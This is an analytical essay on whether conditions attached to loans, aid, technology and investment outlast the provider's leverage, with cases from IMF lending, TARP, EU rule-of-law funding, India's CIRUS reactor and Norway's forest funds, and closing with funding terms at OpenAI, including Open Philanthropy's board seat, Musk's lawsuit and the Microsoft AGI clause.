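Brazil then kept its main budget target, a surplus before interest payments of 4.25 percent of GDP. President Lula's government had raised the target to that level in 2003, above what the IMF required, so the policy was already its own. Argentina, by contrast, began publishing inflation figures far below independent estimates in 2007, and in 2013 the IMF censured it for inaccurate data. As a member, it was still required to give the IMF accurate data, but the IMF no longer had any money to withhold.

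Argentina and Brazil stopped needing the IMF in the same month, so that alone cannot explain why Argentina's policies worsened and Brazil's did not. Their governments wanted different things. To gain its independence, Argentina even sold bonds to Venezuela at higher interest rates than the IMF charged. At the time, the IMF was pressing it to raise utility prices and make a better offer to bondholders who had rejected its debt restructuring. The extra interest gives a rough minimum for what avoiding those demands was worth to the government, including the political value of being seen to break with the IMF.

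In 2008 the IMF, the EU and the World Bank assembled a €20 billion rescue for Hungary. Viktor Orbán's party won the election of April 2010, and talks with the lenders broke down that July. The new government then took over most of the money in the country's private pension funds, which an earlier government had set up in 1998 with World Bank support.

Hungary still needed outside help. In November 2011, with its currency falling, it asked the IMF and the EU for a new credit line, but they never agreed on terms. It did not repay the IMF until August 2013, which was still ahead of schedule. Because the policy change came soon after the election and three years before the repayment, the new government explains it much better than any improvement in Hungary's alternatives to the loan.

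American banks had a better alternative to government money when they repaid their rescue funds in 2009. The US Treasury began buying preferred shares in banks in October 2008 under the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). The shares paid the Treasury 5 percent a year. The original terms barred a bank from buying them back within three years unless it raised new private capital, and set fairly mild limits on executive pay.

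In February 2009, after public anger over bonuses, Congress tightened the pay limits. Top executives at the largest recipients could receive no more than a third of their total pay as bonuses, and only in shares they could not fully own until the bank had repaid. The same law made it easier to leave the program by removing the three-year wait for repayment. In June, ten large banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, returned $68 billion.

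The new limit would have allowed Goldman's chief executive, whose salary was $600,000, a bonus of $300,000. For 2009, after the bank had repaid, it gave him $9 million in shares. That was far below his pay before the crisis, which suggests that public anger restrained the bank even after the legal limit no longer applied to it. Banks that had not repaid could work around the limit by raising salaries. In August 2009 Wells Fargo raised its chief executive's salary from $900,000 to $5.6 million, mostly in shares.

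Banks had other reasons to repay, since the 5 percent dividend was costly and government support made them look weak. *Escaping TARP* (Linus Wilson and Yan Wendy Wu, 2012) found that banks that had paid their chief executives more in 2008 were significantly more likely to leave early. Larger banks with stronger capital and fewer bad loans also left sooner. This supports the idea that pay limits drove some banks out, but the effect of pay is hard to separate completely from that of size, because well-paid executives tend to run large banks, which can raise private money more easily.

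Dinara Bayazitova and Anil Shivdasani (2012), in *Assessing TARP*, found that strong banks opted out of the programme, which let them avoid its conditions from the start. Regulators let the large banks leave in June only after they had shown that they could raise money from private investors without a government guarantee. As a result, the pay limits lasted longest at the banks with the fewest alternatives. This was a serious weakness if the aim was to change how banks pay their executives, but if the aim was to get public money back, a condition that made banks eager to repay was quite useful.

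### Rival lenders

A recipient may also gain an alternative when another lender offers money on different terms. Since the early 2000s, China has become a major source of finance for African governments, usually without asking for the economic reforms that the World Bank requires.

A rival donor can weaken conditions before the recipient signs anything. In *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (2017), Diego Hernandez studied 54 African countries between 1980 and 2013 and found that the World Bank attached significantly fewer conditions to its loans when China was also assisting the country. The Bank was reducing its conditions everywhere while Chinese lending grew, so a simple comparison over time would have been misleading. Hernandez also compared countries that received different amounts of Chinese aid, which makes his evidence stronger.

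The rival can also affect compliance after signing. Mitchell Watkins, in *Undermining Conditionality?*, found that African governments receiving Chinese assistance complied less with World Bank project agreements between 2000 and 2014. If the Bank asks less of governments that have Chinese money, those governments should find it easier to comply, so together the two findings suggest a real loss of leverage. However, Hernandez counted conditions on policy, while the project agreements Watkins studied cover matters such as how a government manages a particular road or school programme.

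Causation could also run the other way, since a government that already resents the Bank's demands may look for Chinese loans and would have complied poorly in any case. Other changes can also coincide with a new loan. In 2004 Angola took a $2 billion oil-backed loan from a Chinese state bank and let its talks with the IMF lapse. Many observers attributed this to the Chinese loan, but oil prices were also rising, so Angola might have let the talks lapse even without it.

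Angola signed a $1.4 billion IMF programme in 2009, after oil prices collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis, even though it still had access to Chinese finance. It returned for a larger one in 2018, after another fall in prices. Its willingness to accept IMF conditions therefore seems to have depended heavily on oil income, though these events are only a partial test. Chinese loans may have helped it refuse the conditions, but they could not replace the IMF when the country was short of dollars.

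### Technology already delivered

A provider of technology can lose its leverage on the day of delivery. In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run. India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not provide for international inspections.

CIRUS started up in 1960. India could make its own fuel for the reactor, and it built a plant to extract plutonium from the spent fuel. On 18 May 1974 it used that plutonium in its first nuclear test. The Indian government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied that it had broken its promise, since the agreement did not define peaceful purposes.

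In 1971 Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, that a nuclear explosion using Canadian-supplied technology would force Canada to reconsider all its nuclear cooperation with India. The threat was credible, and Canada carried it out, suspending cooperation within days of India's 1974 test and ending it in 1976. But Canada could not take back CIRUS, the reactor it had already supplied. It could withhold only future help, especially with a second power reactor that the two countries were building in Rajasthan. India finished that reactor itself, several years late, and kept CIRUS running until 2010.

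Like the gas turbine sold to Arven, the reactor added nothing to b once it was running. The Rajasthan project did add to b, but India judged the loss of Canada's help there acceptable.

Other suppliers responded by trying to prevent a repeat. Seven countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, France and Canada, began meeting in London in 1975 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under the guidelines they published in 1978, a buyer had to accept international inspections and promise not to use the supplies for any nuclear explosive device, which ruled out India's argument about peaceful explosions. Inspections raise the chance that suppliers will detect a breach, and common rules make it harder for a country that breaks its promise to one supplier to turn to another.

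In 1978 the United States banned nuclear fuel exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India refused, which threatened the fuel supply of its American-built power station at Tarapur. France took over the supply in 1982. Inspections continued at Tarapur but did not cover all of India's other sites. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule on full inspections, although India had tested more weapons in 1998 and still refused to give up its weapons.

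India's reasons for the test had little to do with Canada. China had tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, India had fought wars with both China and Pakistan, and it had refused to sign the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. India had probably wanted at least the option of a bomb for years. The reactor gave it the means to build one, and once the reactor was running, Canada had little power to stop India from using it.

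Canada also sold Taiwan a research reactor, similar to CIRUS, that started up in 1973. Like India, Taiwan faced a nuclear-armed China and pursued a secret weapons programme, but it relied on the United States for arms, protection and fuel for its power stations. American pressure stopped its work on extracting plutonium in the late 1970s, and in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected, the United States made Taiwan shut the reactor down. Canada had no more power over the reactor in Taiwan than over the one in India; the difference was that Taiwan still depended on another country that cared about the promise.

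## Commitments that outlasted the pressure

Taiwan gave up its reactor because the United States still had power over Taiwan. Other recipients have kept promises, at least in part, after the provider gave up its strongest means of pressure. The best-documented cases are the countries that joined the European Union in 2004 and 2007.

### After joining the European Union

Eight post-communist countries joined the EU in 2004, along with Cyprus and Malta, and Bulgaria and Romania followed in 2007. To get in, each had to show it was a working democracy and write the whole body of EU law into its own. The EU could withhold membership until the day of entry but could not revoke it afterward, because the treaties contain no way to expel a member. In the inequality from Arven's audit office (c ≤ δpb), b fell sharply on that day. Governments that had adopted the rules only to get in now had much less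 reason to follow them.

Sedelmeier (2008), in *After conditionality*, looked for such a decline using the infringement cases that the European Commission opens against governments it believes have broken EU law. He found that in their first four years of membership, virtually all the new members had better records than virtually all the old ones.

That might not have lasted, so Börzel and Sedelmeier (2017), in *Larger and more law abiding?*, followed new members for ten years after entry. They counted reasoned opinions, the formal warnings that the Commission sends when informal talks have failed and before it can take a government to court. The volume of EU law and the Commission's habits change over time, so they compared each new member with the median old member in the same year. The eastern members still did better than the old ones. Greece, Spain and Portugal, which joined in the 1980s,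 did much worse, and by their sixth year they had more than twice as many infringements as the old members.

Both the southern and the eastern countries were poorer than the existing members and had weaker administrations. But the EU had made the eastern candidates adopt its law before entry and had regularly assessed their progress, which it had not done with the southern ones. Börzel and Sedelmeier tested this explanation with regressions that controlled for each country's size, support for the EU, and either wealth or quality of bureaucracy. Countries that had gone through the pre-entry process had fewer infringements, but the effect was statistically significant in only about half of the regressions.

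The process may have lasted because of the institutions and attitudes it left behind. Sedelmeier (2016), in *Compliance after conditionality*, points to the specialised offices that candidates built to put large amounts of EU law into effect quickly. A ministry that already has trained staff can apply the next directive with little extra effort, so c stays low even after b has fallen. Politicians in these countries may also have learned, through years of assessment, to see compliance as part of being a respectable member.

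A good infringement record can hide poor enforcement, because the Commission can pursue only the breaches it knows about and relies on citizens and companies to report many of them. According to earlier research summarised in Ademmer's *Capitalist diversity and compliance* (2018), the eastern members were good at copying EU law into national law but struggled to implement it. Börzel and Sedelmeier argue that old members have the same problem. They cite a study of 24 directives in which the gap between law and practice was no wider in the new members, except in social policy.

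Levitz and Pop-Eleches (2010), in *Why No Backsliding?*, asked whether democracy and the quality of government had also held up, using Freedom House and World Bank ratings for 28 post-communist countries between 1990 and 2007. The new members' average ratings worsened somewhat after they joined the EU, but countries outside the EU did no better. After adjusting for differences that predated the EU's influence, such as religion, urbanisation and time in the Soviet Union, they found that the new members still outperformed their neighbours on political rights and control of corruption. Reform had slowed in the new members, which they described as "coasting along," and politics had become somewhat less stable.

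They did not think that goodwill explained this. New members depended heavily on EU trade and conditional EU grants, and their citizens could now work and travel in the West and compare governments. The EU had swapped one huge reward for a stream of smaller ones that it could still interrupt, much as Arven's bank replaced its tranches with a renewable credit line.

These results cover only the first few years of membership. LSE (2020) summarised research that found most eastern members had since reversed some of their progress against corruption. Minority protections lasted better. In Romania, Bulgaria, Slovakia and Estonia, parties that favoured minority rights kept pressing for reform after entry, while corruption control had no comparable party behind it.

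### Hungary and Poland

The biggest reversals came later, in Hungary and Poland, which had both met the EU's democratic conditions when they joined. Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in Hungary in 2010, wrote a new constitution and put its allies in charge of the main courts, the prosecution service and many universities. In Poland, the Law and Justice party governed from 2015 to 2023. *Poland's Rule-of-Law Repair* (Wójcik, 2025) lists the damage the party did to the Constitutional Tribunal and to the council that helps appoint judges.

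Hungary's record on ordinary EU law meanwhile stayed middling, and Poland's got worse. Börzel and Sedelmeier explain the contrast partly by the EU's different powers over ordinary law and democratic values. If a country breaks an ordinary rule, the EU's court can fine it. A breach of basic democratic values comes under Article 7 of the EU treaty, which allows the other governments to suspend a member's voting rights only if all of them first agree that the breach is serious and persistent. Hungary and Poland could each block that agreement to protect the other.

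The EU then adopted a regulation in 2020 that lets it suspend funding if breaches of the rule of law harm its budget or seriously risk doing so. The Commission proposes the measure and a qualified majority of governments must approve it, so a single government friendly to the targeted country cannot block it.

The EU used the regulation against Hungary in December 2022, suspending about €6.3 billion, or 55 percent of commitments under three programmes of cohesion funding for poorer regions. It also barred new research and exchange grants to universities that Orbán's government had handed to trusts run largely by political allies. Two other sets of rules blocked more money. Hungary could draw on the EU's pandemic recovery fund only after meeting 27 "super milestones" on corruption and the courts, and it could receive much of its remaining cohesion money only if it respected the EU's charter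 of rights. *Unfreezing EU Funds Without Melting the Rule of Law* (John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele, Verfassungsblog, 2026) puts the total at around €36 billion. The recovery and cohesion rules also blocked Poland's money.

| Date | Decision | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | EU suspends Hungarian funds under the 2020 regulation | €6.3 billion |
| December 2023 | Commission releases cohesion money to Hungary | €10.2 billion |
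| February 2024 | Commission unblocks cohesion and recovery money for Poland | €137 billion |
| October 2026 | EU lifts Hungary's 2022 suspension | €4.2 billion |
| November 2026 | Commission largely approves Hungary's recovery-fund request | Up to €10 billion |

Some of the cost fell on people who had done nothing wrong. The regulation requires a government to keep paying the final recipients of suspended funds, but CEPS (2026) notes that Hungary's programmes had not started when the EU suspended them, so nobody yet had a claim to the money. The ban on grants affected 21 universities with about 60 percent of Hungary's students and staff, according to European Law Blog's *Who Bears the Costs of Systemic Rule of Law Breaches?*. Six of them sued and lost. The General Court held that the EU could withhold money without showing that the universities had broken any rule.

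Orbán also had leverage over the EU. In December 2023 he was threatening to veto support for Ukraine, and the Commission released the €10.2 billion on the eve of the summit that was to discuss it, as Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) reported. Hungary had passed a judicial reform that the Commission judged sufficient, but Morijn and Scheppele call this a paper reform and the payment a political ploy. The European Parliament sued to annul the release, and in February 2026 an Advocate General, whose opinions advise but do not bind the EU's top court, sided with the Parliament. She argued that the Commission may not pay until the required laws are in force and "effectively being applied", according to *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2026).

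Donald Tusk's coalition won Poland's 2023 election and pledged to restore independent courts. Two months after he took office, the Commission unblocked up to €137 billion for Poland on the basis of that pledge. But Poland's president can veto laws, and the coalition lacks the three-fifths majority needed to override him. President Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice backed, vetoed a reform of the judicial council in February 2026 (Notes from Poland, *President vetoes bill reforming judicial body at heart of Poland's rule-of-law crisis*, 2026). On 1 December he vetoed another bill, which was meant to settle the status of improperly appointed judges (Notes from Poland, *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges*, 2026).

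The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, paused about 1,600 Polish cases in 2023 to give the government time. It has now resumed them, and the justice minister expects compensation to exceed €12 million, according to Antena 3's *„Ne confruntăm cu Armaghedonul”. Polonia riscă să plătească milioane de euro*. Even several times that amount would be tiny compared with the money the EU has already unblocked.

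Poland's record is mixed. Rzeczpospolita's *Polska liderem odnowy. Wskaźnik Praworządności WJP 2026* (2026) reports that Poland ranked 32nd of 143 countries in the World Justice Project's index and was one of the few to resist a worldwide decline in the rule of law. But the index covers much more than the disputed judicial appointments.

Hungary changed course after Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the election of 12 April 2026 with 141 of the 199 seats, enough to amend the constitution. In May Magyar and the Commission agreed on terms for releasing €16.4 billion. In July Hungary's parliament ended the term of the president Orbán's party had installed, and the Commission confirmed that the country would join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget (Wahl, 2026, in *Hungary*). In October the EU lifted the 2022 suspension, freeing €4.2 billion, and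 reopened its research and exchange programmes (Euronews, *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn*, 2026). The suspension had first covered €6.3 billion, but suspended money eventually expires, and Hungary had lost about €1 billion at the end of 2024 and a similar amount a year later.

In November the Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of the 127 conditions for its recovery money. The unmet condition was a report on tax rules, and the Commission may reduce the payment if Hungary does not resolve the issue, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary's €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark*. About €2.2 billion more depends on reforms to academic freedom.

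It is unclear how much the frozen money influenced the election. Orbán's government held out against the freeze for more than three years, but the freeze gave Magyar a simple campaign promise, to bring the money home. Hungarians were also judging 16 years of Orbán and repeated corruption scandals, and no study has yet separated these influences.

Hungary had to act before it was paid and met almost every condition, while Poland was paid first and has struggled. Morijn and Scheppele conclude that the EU gave up its leverage in Poland. For Hungary, they recommended withholding the money until the president and the Constitutional Court had accepted the reforms, so that voters would blame them for any delay. The same approach might not have worked in Poland, because Magyar had the votes to remove a hostile president and Tusk did not. A president from the opposing camp might also have been happy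 to see Tusk's government go without the money. Paying Poland first was a mistake that probably lost the EU some leverage over the president, but it had little over him anyway.

### Cambodia's garment factories

Until 2005, rich countries limited clothing imports with quotas for each exporting country. In 1999 the United States agreed to raise Cambodia's quotas by up to 14 percent a year if working conditions in Cambodia's garment industry substantially complied with Cambodian labour law and international standards. The maximum annual increase was later raised to 18 percent.

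The bonus went to the whole country, so one factory could mistreat its workers and still benefit from other factories' good behaviour. To prevent this, Cambodia's government gave export licences only to factories that admitted inspectors from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations labour agency. Inspections began in 2001, and the ILO published the names of factories that failed to fix the problems it found.

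The quotas ended worldwide on 1 January 2005, and the American bonus ended with them. Cambodia continued the inspections and still required exporters to take part. Its garment exports kept growing until the financial crisis, helped by temporary American and European limits on Chinese clothing.

Foreign brands took over part of the United States' role. Nike had stopped buying from Cambodia in 2000, after the BBC reported child labour at a supplier, and came back once the ILO was inspecting. For a factory selling to such a brand, b was now the value of the brand's orders.

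In *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance* (2012), Debra Ang, Drusilla Brown, Rajeev Dehejia and Raymond Robertson used the ILO's inspection records and found that factories supplying a brand with a reputation to protect complied with more of the rules. After the ILO stopped naming individual factories in 2006, improvement slowed, but factories did not fall back to their original level of compliance. The ILO began publishing names again in 2014.

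Inspectors can check a fire exit or a payslip more easily than they can tell whether workers are free to organise. A 2013 report from Stanford Law School and the Worker Rights Consortium, a labour monitoring group, found that real wages had fallen during the programme and that employers had moved many workers onto short-term contracts, which made it easier to get rid of union members. In January 2014 Cambodian police shot dead at least four people during a strike over pay. The EU withdrew part of Cambodia's trade preferences in 2020, partly over labour rights. The improvements that lasted were mainly ones that buyers could see and that took little power away from employers.

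### From a rescue condition to a law

In spring 2020, when the pandemic had grounded most of its aircraft, Air France received €7 billion in loans and guarantees from the French government. The finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, attached environmental conditions. The airline was to give up domestic routes where a train could make the journey in under two and a half hours, unless the flight fed a connecting one.

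When a condition makes one airline abandon a route, a competitor can take it over. France closed this gap with a 2021 climate law that applied a similar limit to every airline. The ban took effect in May 2023, after Air France's parent company had repaid the guaranteed loan and, in April, paid to end the remaining state-aid restrictions. The government could therefore no longer use the rescue money to hold the airline to its promise, but the law did not depend on the loan.

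| What the government asked of Air France | What became general law |
|---|---|
| Drop domestic flights where the train takes under 2.5 hours, except for connections | A similar ban for all airlines, but only where trains run often enough for a day trip |
| Use 2 percent sustainable fuel by 2025 | An EU rule that fuel suppliers must blend in 2 percent from 2025 |
| Halve emissions from domestic flights by the end of 2024 | No equivalent |

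The ban initially covered only three routes, from Paris-Orly to Bordeaux, Lyon and Nantes, and Air France had already stopped flying them. Flights from Paris's other main airport, Charles de Gaulle, continued because the trains from there were too slow or too infrequent. EU rules limit such a ban to three years at a time, so French governments must periodically decide whether to renew it.

The law had other sources besides the rescue. A citizens' assembly on climate, made up of 150 people chosen by lot, had proposed banning flights wherever the train took under four hours. The government settled on the limit it had already set for Air France, so the condition probably influenced the law's details more than its existence. The fuel target was also a national goal before the rescue.

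Still, the commitment changed who wanted a law. An airline that has already left a route loses nothing when a law bans all airlines from flying it, and the ban keeps rivals from taking its place. France's airports did stand to lose, and they complained to the European Commission without success.

### Four ways to make a promise last

Unless a provider keeps physical control over what it supplies, as with technical locks on chips, it has to arrange in advance for a promise to last. The simplest way is to require prior actions, as the EU did on a huge scale by making candidates change their laws before they could join. But the recipient may pass a law and not apply it, or repeal it later. Kenya, for example, repeatedly reversed the grain reform it had promised the World Bank in return for funding.

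The Advocate General's test, that a law must be working and not merely passed, would identify the reforms that exist only on paper, but it takes time to apply. All payments from the EU's recovery fund must be made by 31 December 2026, which left Hungary's new government less than eight months. Members of the European Parliament who visited Budapest shortly before the October decision thought the reforms largely met the conditions but had yet to show their effect in practice (Freund (2026), in *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden*).

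Providers can avoid judging laws by paying for results. In 2008 Norway pledged up to $1 billion to Brazil's new Amazon Fund. Brazil could raise $5 for each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoided by keeping deforestation below its average over an earlier ten-year period. Norway had paid about $1.2 billion by 2018. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell from about 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to 4,600 in 2012, but more than half of that decline came before the fund existed, so the payments partly rewarded what Brazil had already done.

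Jair Bolsonaro became president in 2019 and dissolved the committees that ran the Amazon Fund. Norway stopped paying, which was all it could do. Annual deforestation reached about 13,000 square kilometres in 2021, then fell again after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva returned to office in 2023 and revived the fund. The money was available to both presidents on similar terms, but only Lula wanted it enough to protect the forest.

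Paying for results can also fail because the money comes too late. Norway promised Indonesia up to $1 billion in 2010, and Indonesia suspended new licences to clear primary forest and peatland the next year. Most of the money depended on measured cuts in emissions. Indonesia ended the agreement in September 2021, when it was still waiting for $56 million it had earned for 2016–17. A dollar that arrives four years late is worth about 66 cents at Arven's discount factor of 0.9. Yet Indonesia had made the licence ban permanent in 2019 and kept it after the agreement ended. The two countries signed a new agreement in 2022.

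The US Millennium Challenge Corporation, an aid agency founded in 2004, offers large grants, usually spread over five years, to poor countries that are already fairly well governed. It scores countries on about 20 indicators, using data from outside bodies such as the World Bank and Freedom House. To qualify, a country normally has to pass at least half of the indicators, including those for corruption and democratic rights. The agency does not need to extract promises of reform because it picks governments that have already shown some commitment of their own to it.

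The drawback is that the money goes to the countries that need the least persuading. Governments can also change after they qualify. Madagascar signed the agency's first agreement in 2005, but the agency ended it in 2009 after a military-backed takeover. The hope of qualifying may still encourage other countries to reform, though that effect is strongest before they get the money.

The remaining approach is to build support for the policy among people or institutions that will defend it. Minority parties in eastern Europe played this role, as did the Ukrainians who protested when parliament took away the anti-corruption agencies' independence. This is probably the most durable method, because defenders inside the country can keep pressuring the government long after the provider has gone. However, a provider cannot easily create such defenders, and a hostile government can take over an institution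 by replacing the people who run it, as the Hungarian and Polish governments did with their courts.

The same method also preserves policies that the funder opposes. Poland's Law and Justice party left behind a president's veto, a Constitutional Tribunal and many judges who owe their posts to its reforms. These have protected the reforms, although the current government wants to undo them and the EU paid Poland to do so.

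### Would they have kept the promise anyway?

A sceptic could argue that most of these successes did not depend on the provider. Eastern Europeans wanted to live in Western-style democracies, Brazil already had a plan to save the Amazon, and Air France's domestic network was losing money before the pandemic. The recipient's own benefit from the policy, w in the inequality, may have exceeded c all along. If so, the provider's money at most led recipients to adopt the policies sooner.

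A policy's persistence does not by itself show whether outside pressure led to it, but a reversal can help show this. If a government drops a policy as soon as the pressure ends, the pressure was probably part of the reason for the policy, unless a new government with different views has taken over. Hungary's reversal came six years after it joined the EU, under a new government, so it does not show that earlier governments had reformed only to join.

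To address the objection, Levitz and Pop-Eleches compared EU members with post-communist countries that had no prospect of joining. Their adjustments for history deal with part of the problem. But the EU offered membership to the countries with the best prospects for democracy, and no list of historical variables captures everything that made them promising. The comparison with southern Europe is better in one respect, because Greece, Spain and Portugal also became members, but the two groups joined some 20 years apart.

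In *The Brazilian Amazon's Double Reversal of Deforestation* (2019), Robin Burgess, Francisco Costa and Benjamin Olken compared land just inside Brazil's border with similar land just outside it. Brazil's side had been losing forest much faster, but the gap disappeared in the mid-2000s, when the government tightened enforcement, and returned after it relaxed its policies in the 2010s. This is strong evidence that Brazil's own policies affected deforestation, but not that Norway's money did, since the gap closed before the Amazon Fund opened.

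The best evidence of Norway's effect comes from Guyana, which Norway offered up to $250 million to keep deforestation very low between 2010 and 2015. Anand Roopsind, Brent Sohngen and Jodi Brandt (2019) compared Guyana with a combination of other countries that, taken together, had previously had similar tree loss. They found that the programme cut tree loss by 35 percent. Tree loss rose after the payments ended.

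*Does Conditionality Work?* (Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher, 2012) compares countries that could hope to qualify for Millennium Challenge Corporation grants with countries that could not, before and after the United States announced the scheme. Control of corruption improved in the potentially eligible countries soon after the announcement, before anyone had received a grant. The effect weakened as governments became less sure when the money would come and how much there would be.

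The evidence from Cambodia falls in between. Nearly all its exporting factories went through the same quota scheme, so there is no comparison group to show what they would have done without it. But researchers could compare progress before and after the ILO stopped naming factories in 2006. Improvement slowed afterwards, which suggests that publicity had been pushing factories to do more than they would have done on their own. No such comparison is possible for Air France, a single company in a pandemic.

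## Conditions attached to AI companies' capital and contracts

Donors, investors, buyers and governments have all attached conditions to their dealings with AI companies. As with Air France, no comparable company shows what would have happened without each condition. But lawsuits and official filings have put many of the terms on record, and they often show what the provider asked for, how much the recipient needed the deal, and which terms lasted after that need had passed.

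### Open Philanthropy's board seat

In March 2017 the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy announced that it would give $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory and later the developer of ChatGPT. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected more benefit from this partnership than from the money.

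The published terms required no particular safety practice, and OpenAI could spend the grant as it liked. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) and for more study of future policy problems. Under these terms, OpenAI's conduct could affect its funding only when the grant came up for renewal. Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a fuller one after the third year, when it would consider whether OpenAI was a positive force for safety or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping to make it one.

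Open Philanthropy's refusal to renew the grant would not have hurt OpenAI much. Open Philanthropy often avoided supplying too large a share of any group's budget, and it was comfortable with this grant because OpenAI had other significant sources of money. This practice sensibly helps protect grantees from collapse when a donor leaves, but it also keeps b, the value of the money over the recipient's outside option, small. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, an anonymous commenter who had reviewed the communications recalls that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the grant but did not press for it.

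Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, drew a harsher conclusion. He reasoned that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously the endorsement of a leading funder of AI safety. On that view, the donor gave OpenAI both money and the benefit of its reputation in exchange for the seat.

OpenAI needed the grant even less after 2019, when it set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, a hundred times Open Philanthropy's yearly payment. Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded the rival company Anthropic. The commenter credits him with making room for safety and governance concerns but adds that it is hard to prove what any one director changed.

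Unlike loan conditions, a board seat gives the funder a say in the company's decisions, and that say can outlast the payments. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021, and in November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman. They had the legal power to do so, but Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Altman was back within five days, and Toner left the board. The directors could not enforce their decision because the employees they needed to run the company could move to Microsoft.

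### Musk's $38 million

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million before leaving its board in 2018, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Early that year he had proposed taking control, either through a majority stake in a profit-making subsidiary or by merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. The other founders refused. OpenAI said at the time that he was leaving to avoid a future conflict of interest with Tesla, which was doing more AI work.

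Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had broken its promise to remain a non-profit. He demanded up to $134 billion and the removal of Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder. His main claim was breach of charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had failed to use his gifts for the purpose he gave them for. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations had no conditions attached. They also denied that OpenAI had ever promised to stay a non-profit permanently, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and pointed out that Musk himself had proposed a for-profit structure.

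OpenAI won on a simpler defence, that Musk had sued too late. OpenAI (2025) had asked the court to reject his unjust enrichment claim partly because the law allowed only two or three years to bring it. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that any harm to Musk came before the cut-off dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict. The jurors answered only the questions about timing (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026), so nobody has ruled on whether OpenAI made the promise or broke it.

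Musk announced an appeal, but he cannot normally bring one until the judge has resolved the whole case, and she left his competition claims for a second phase. On 19 May he asked her for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. As of August she had not granted it and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal analysis. His company xAI did file an appeal, but in a different lawsuit, over trade secrets. In July the judge appointed a mediator, so a settlement could end the dispute before any court examines the promise.

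After 2018, Musk had nothing left to withhold, so he could only turn to the courts. By the time of the verdict, OpenAI was worth $852 billion, and his donations were less than 0.01 percent of that. The vagueness of the promise also hurt him in court. OpenAI moved away from its original form in stages over several years, so a donor who waited to see whether the changes amounted to a breach could miss the deadline to sue. A written term with a date and a measurable trigger, such as repayment if OpenAI issued shares to investors, would have made it clear when to sue.

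### Microsoft's exclusivity and the AGI clause

Musk's remaining claims challenge the funding that replaced his. He and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition through an exclusive licence, exclusive supply of compute, and limits on OpenAI's investors' freedom to back rivals. The judge has said she doubts these claims because competition in AI is fierce, but she has asked for fuller arguments before deciding.

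When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, its main condition was that OpenAI buy computing only from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Much of the investment therefore came back to Microsoft as revenue, and customers who wanted OpenAI's models through a large cloud provider had to use Azure. OpenAI had few alternatives because training large models was already too expensive for its donors, and Google, one of the few other companies with enough compute, owned a competing laboratory.

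OpenAI obtained a condition of its own, the AGI clause, which limited Microsoft's licence to technology developed before artificial general intelligence (AGI), however much Microsoft invested. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had reached it.

The clause also gave OpenAI a threat, since declaring AGI would cut off its largest backer. But the threat was difficult to carry out against the only company supplying OpenAI's compute. The two companies reportedly agreed later to define AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, a test that was easier to measure but had little to do with safety.

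OpenAI found other suppliers in 2025, starting with the Stargate data-centre project announced that January with Oracle and SoftBank. The terms then changed in steps.

| Date | Exclusivity | AGI clause |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI buys compute only from Microsoft | Licence excludes AGI, and OpenAI's board decides when it arrives |
| January 2025 | Microsoft may match rival offers to supply new capacity | Unchanged |
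| October 2025 | OpenAI may buy compute anywhere, but Azure keeps sole rights to sell programming access to its models | An outside panel must confirm AGI, and Microsoft's licence to models and products runs to 2032 regardless |
| April 2026 | Any cloud provider may sell OpenAI's products | Removed |

The immediate cause of the last change was OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft feared would violate its contract with OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Microsoft gave up exclusivity instead of suing. It kept a non-exclusive licence until 2032 and a share of OpenAI's revenue, now capped, until 2030. It also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own sales of OpenAI's models.

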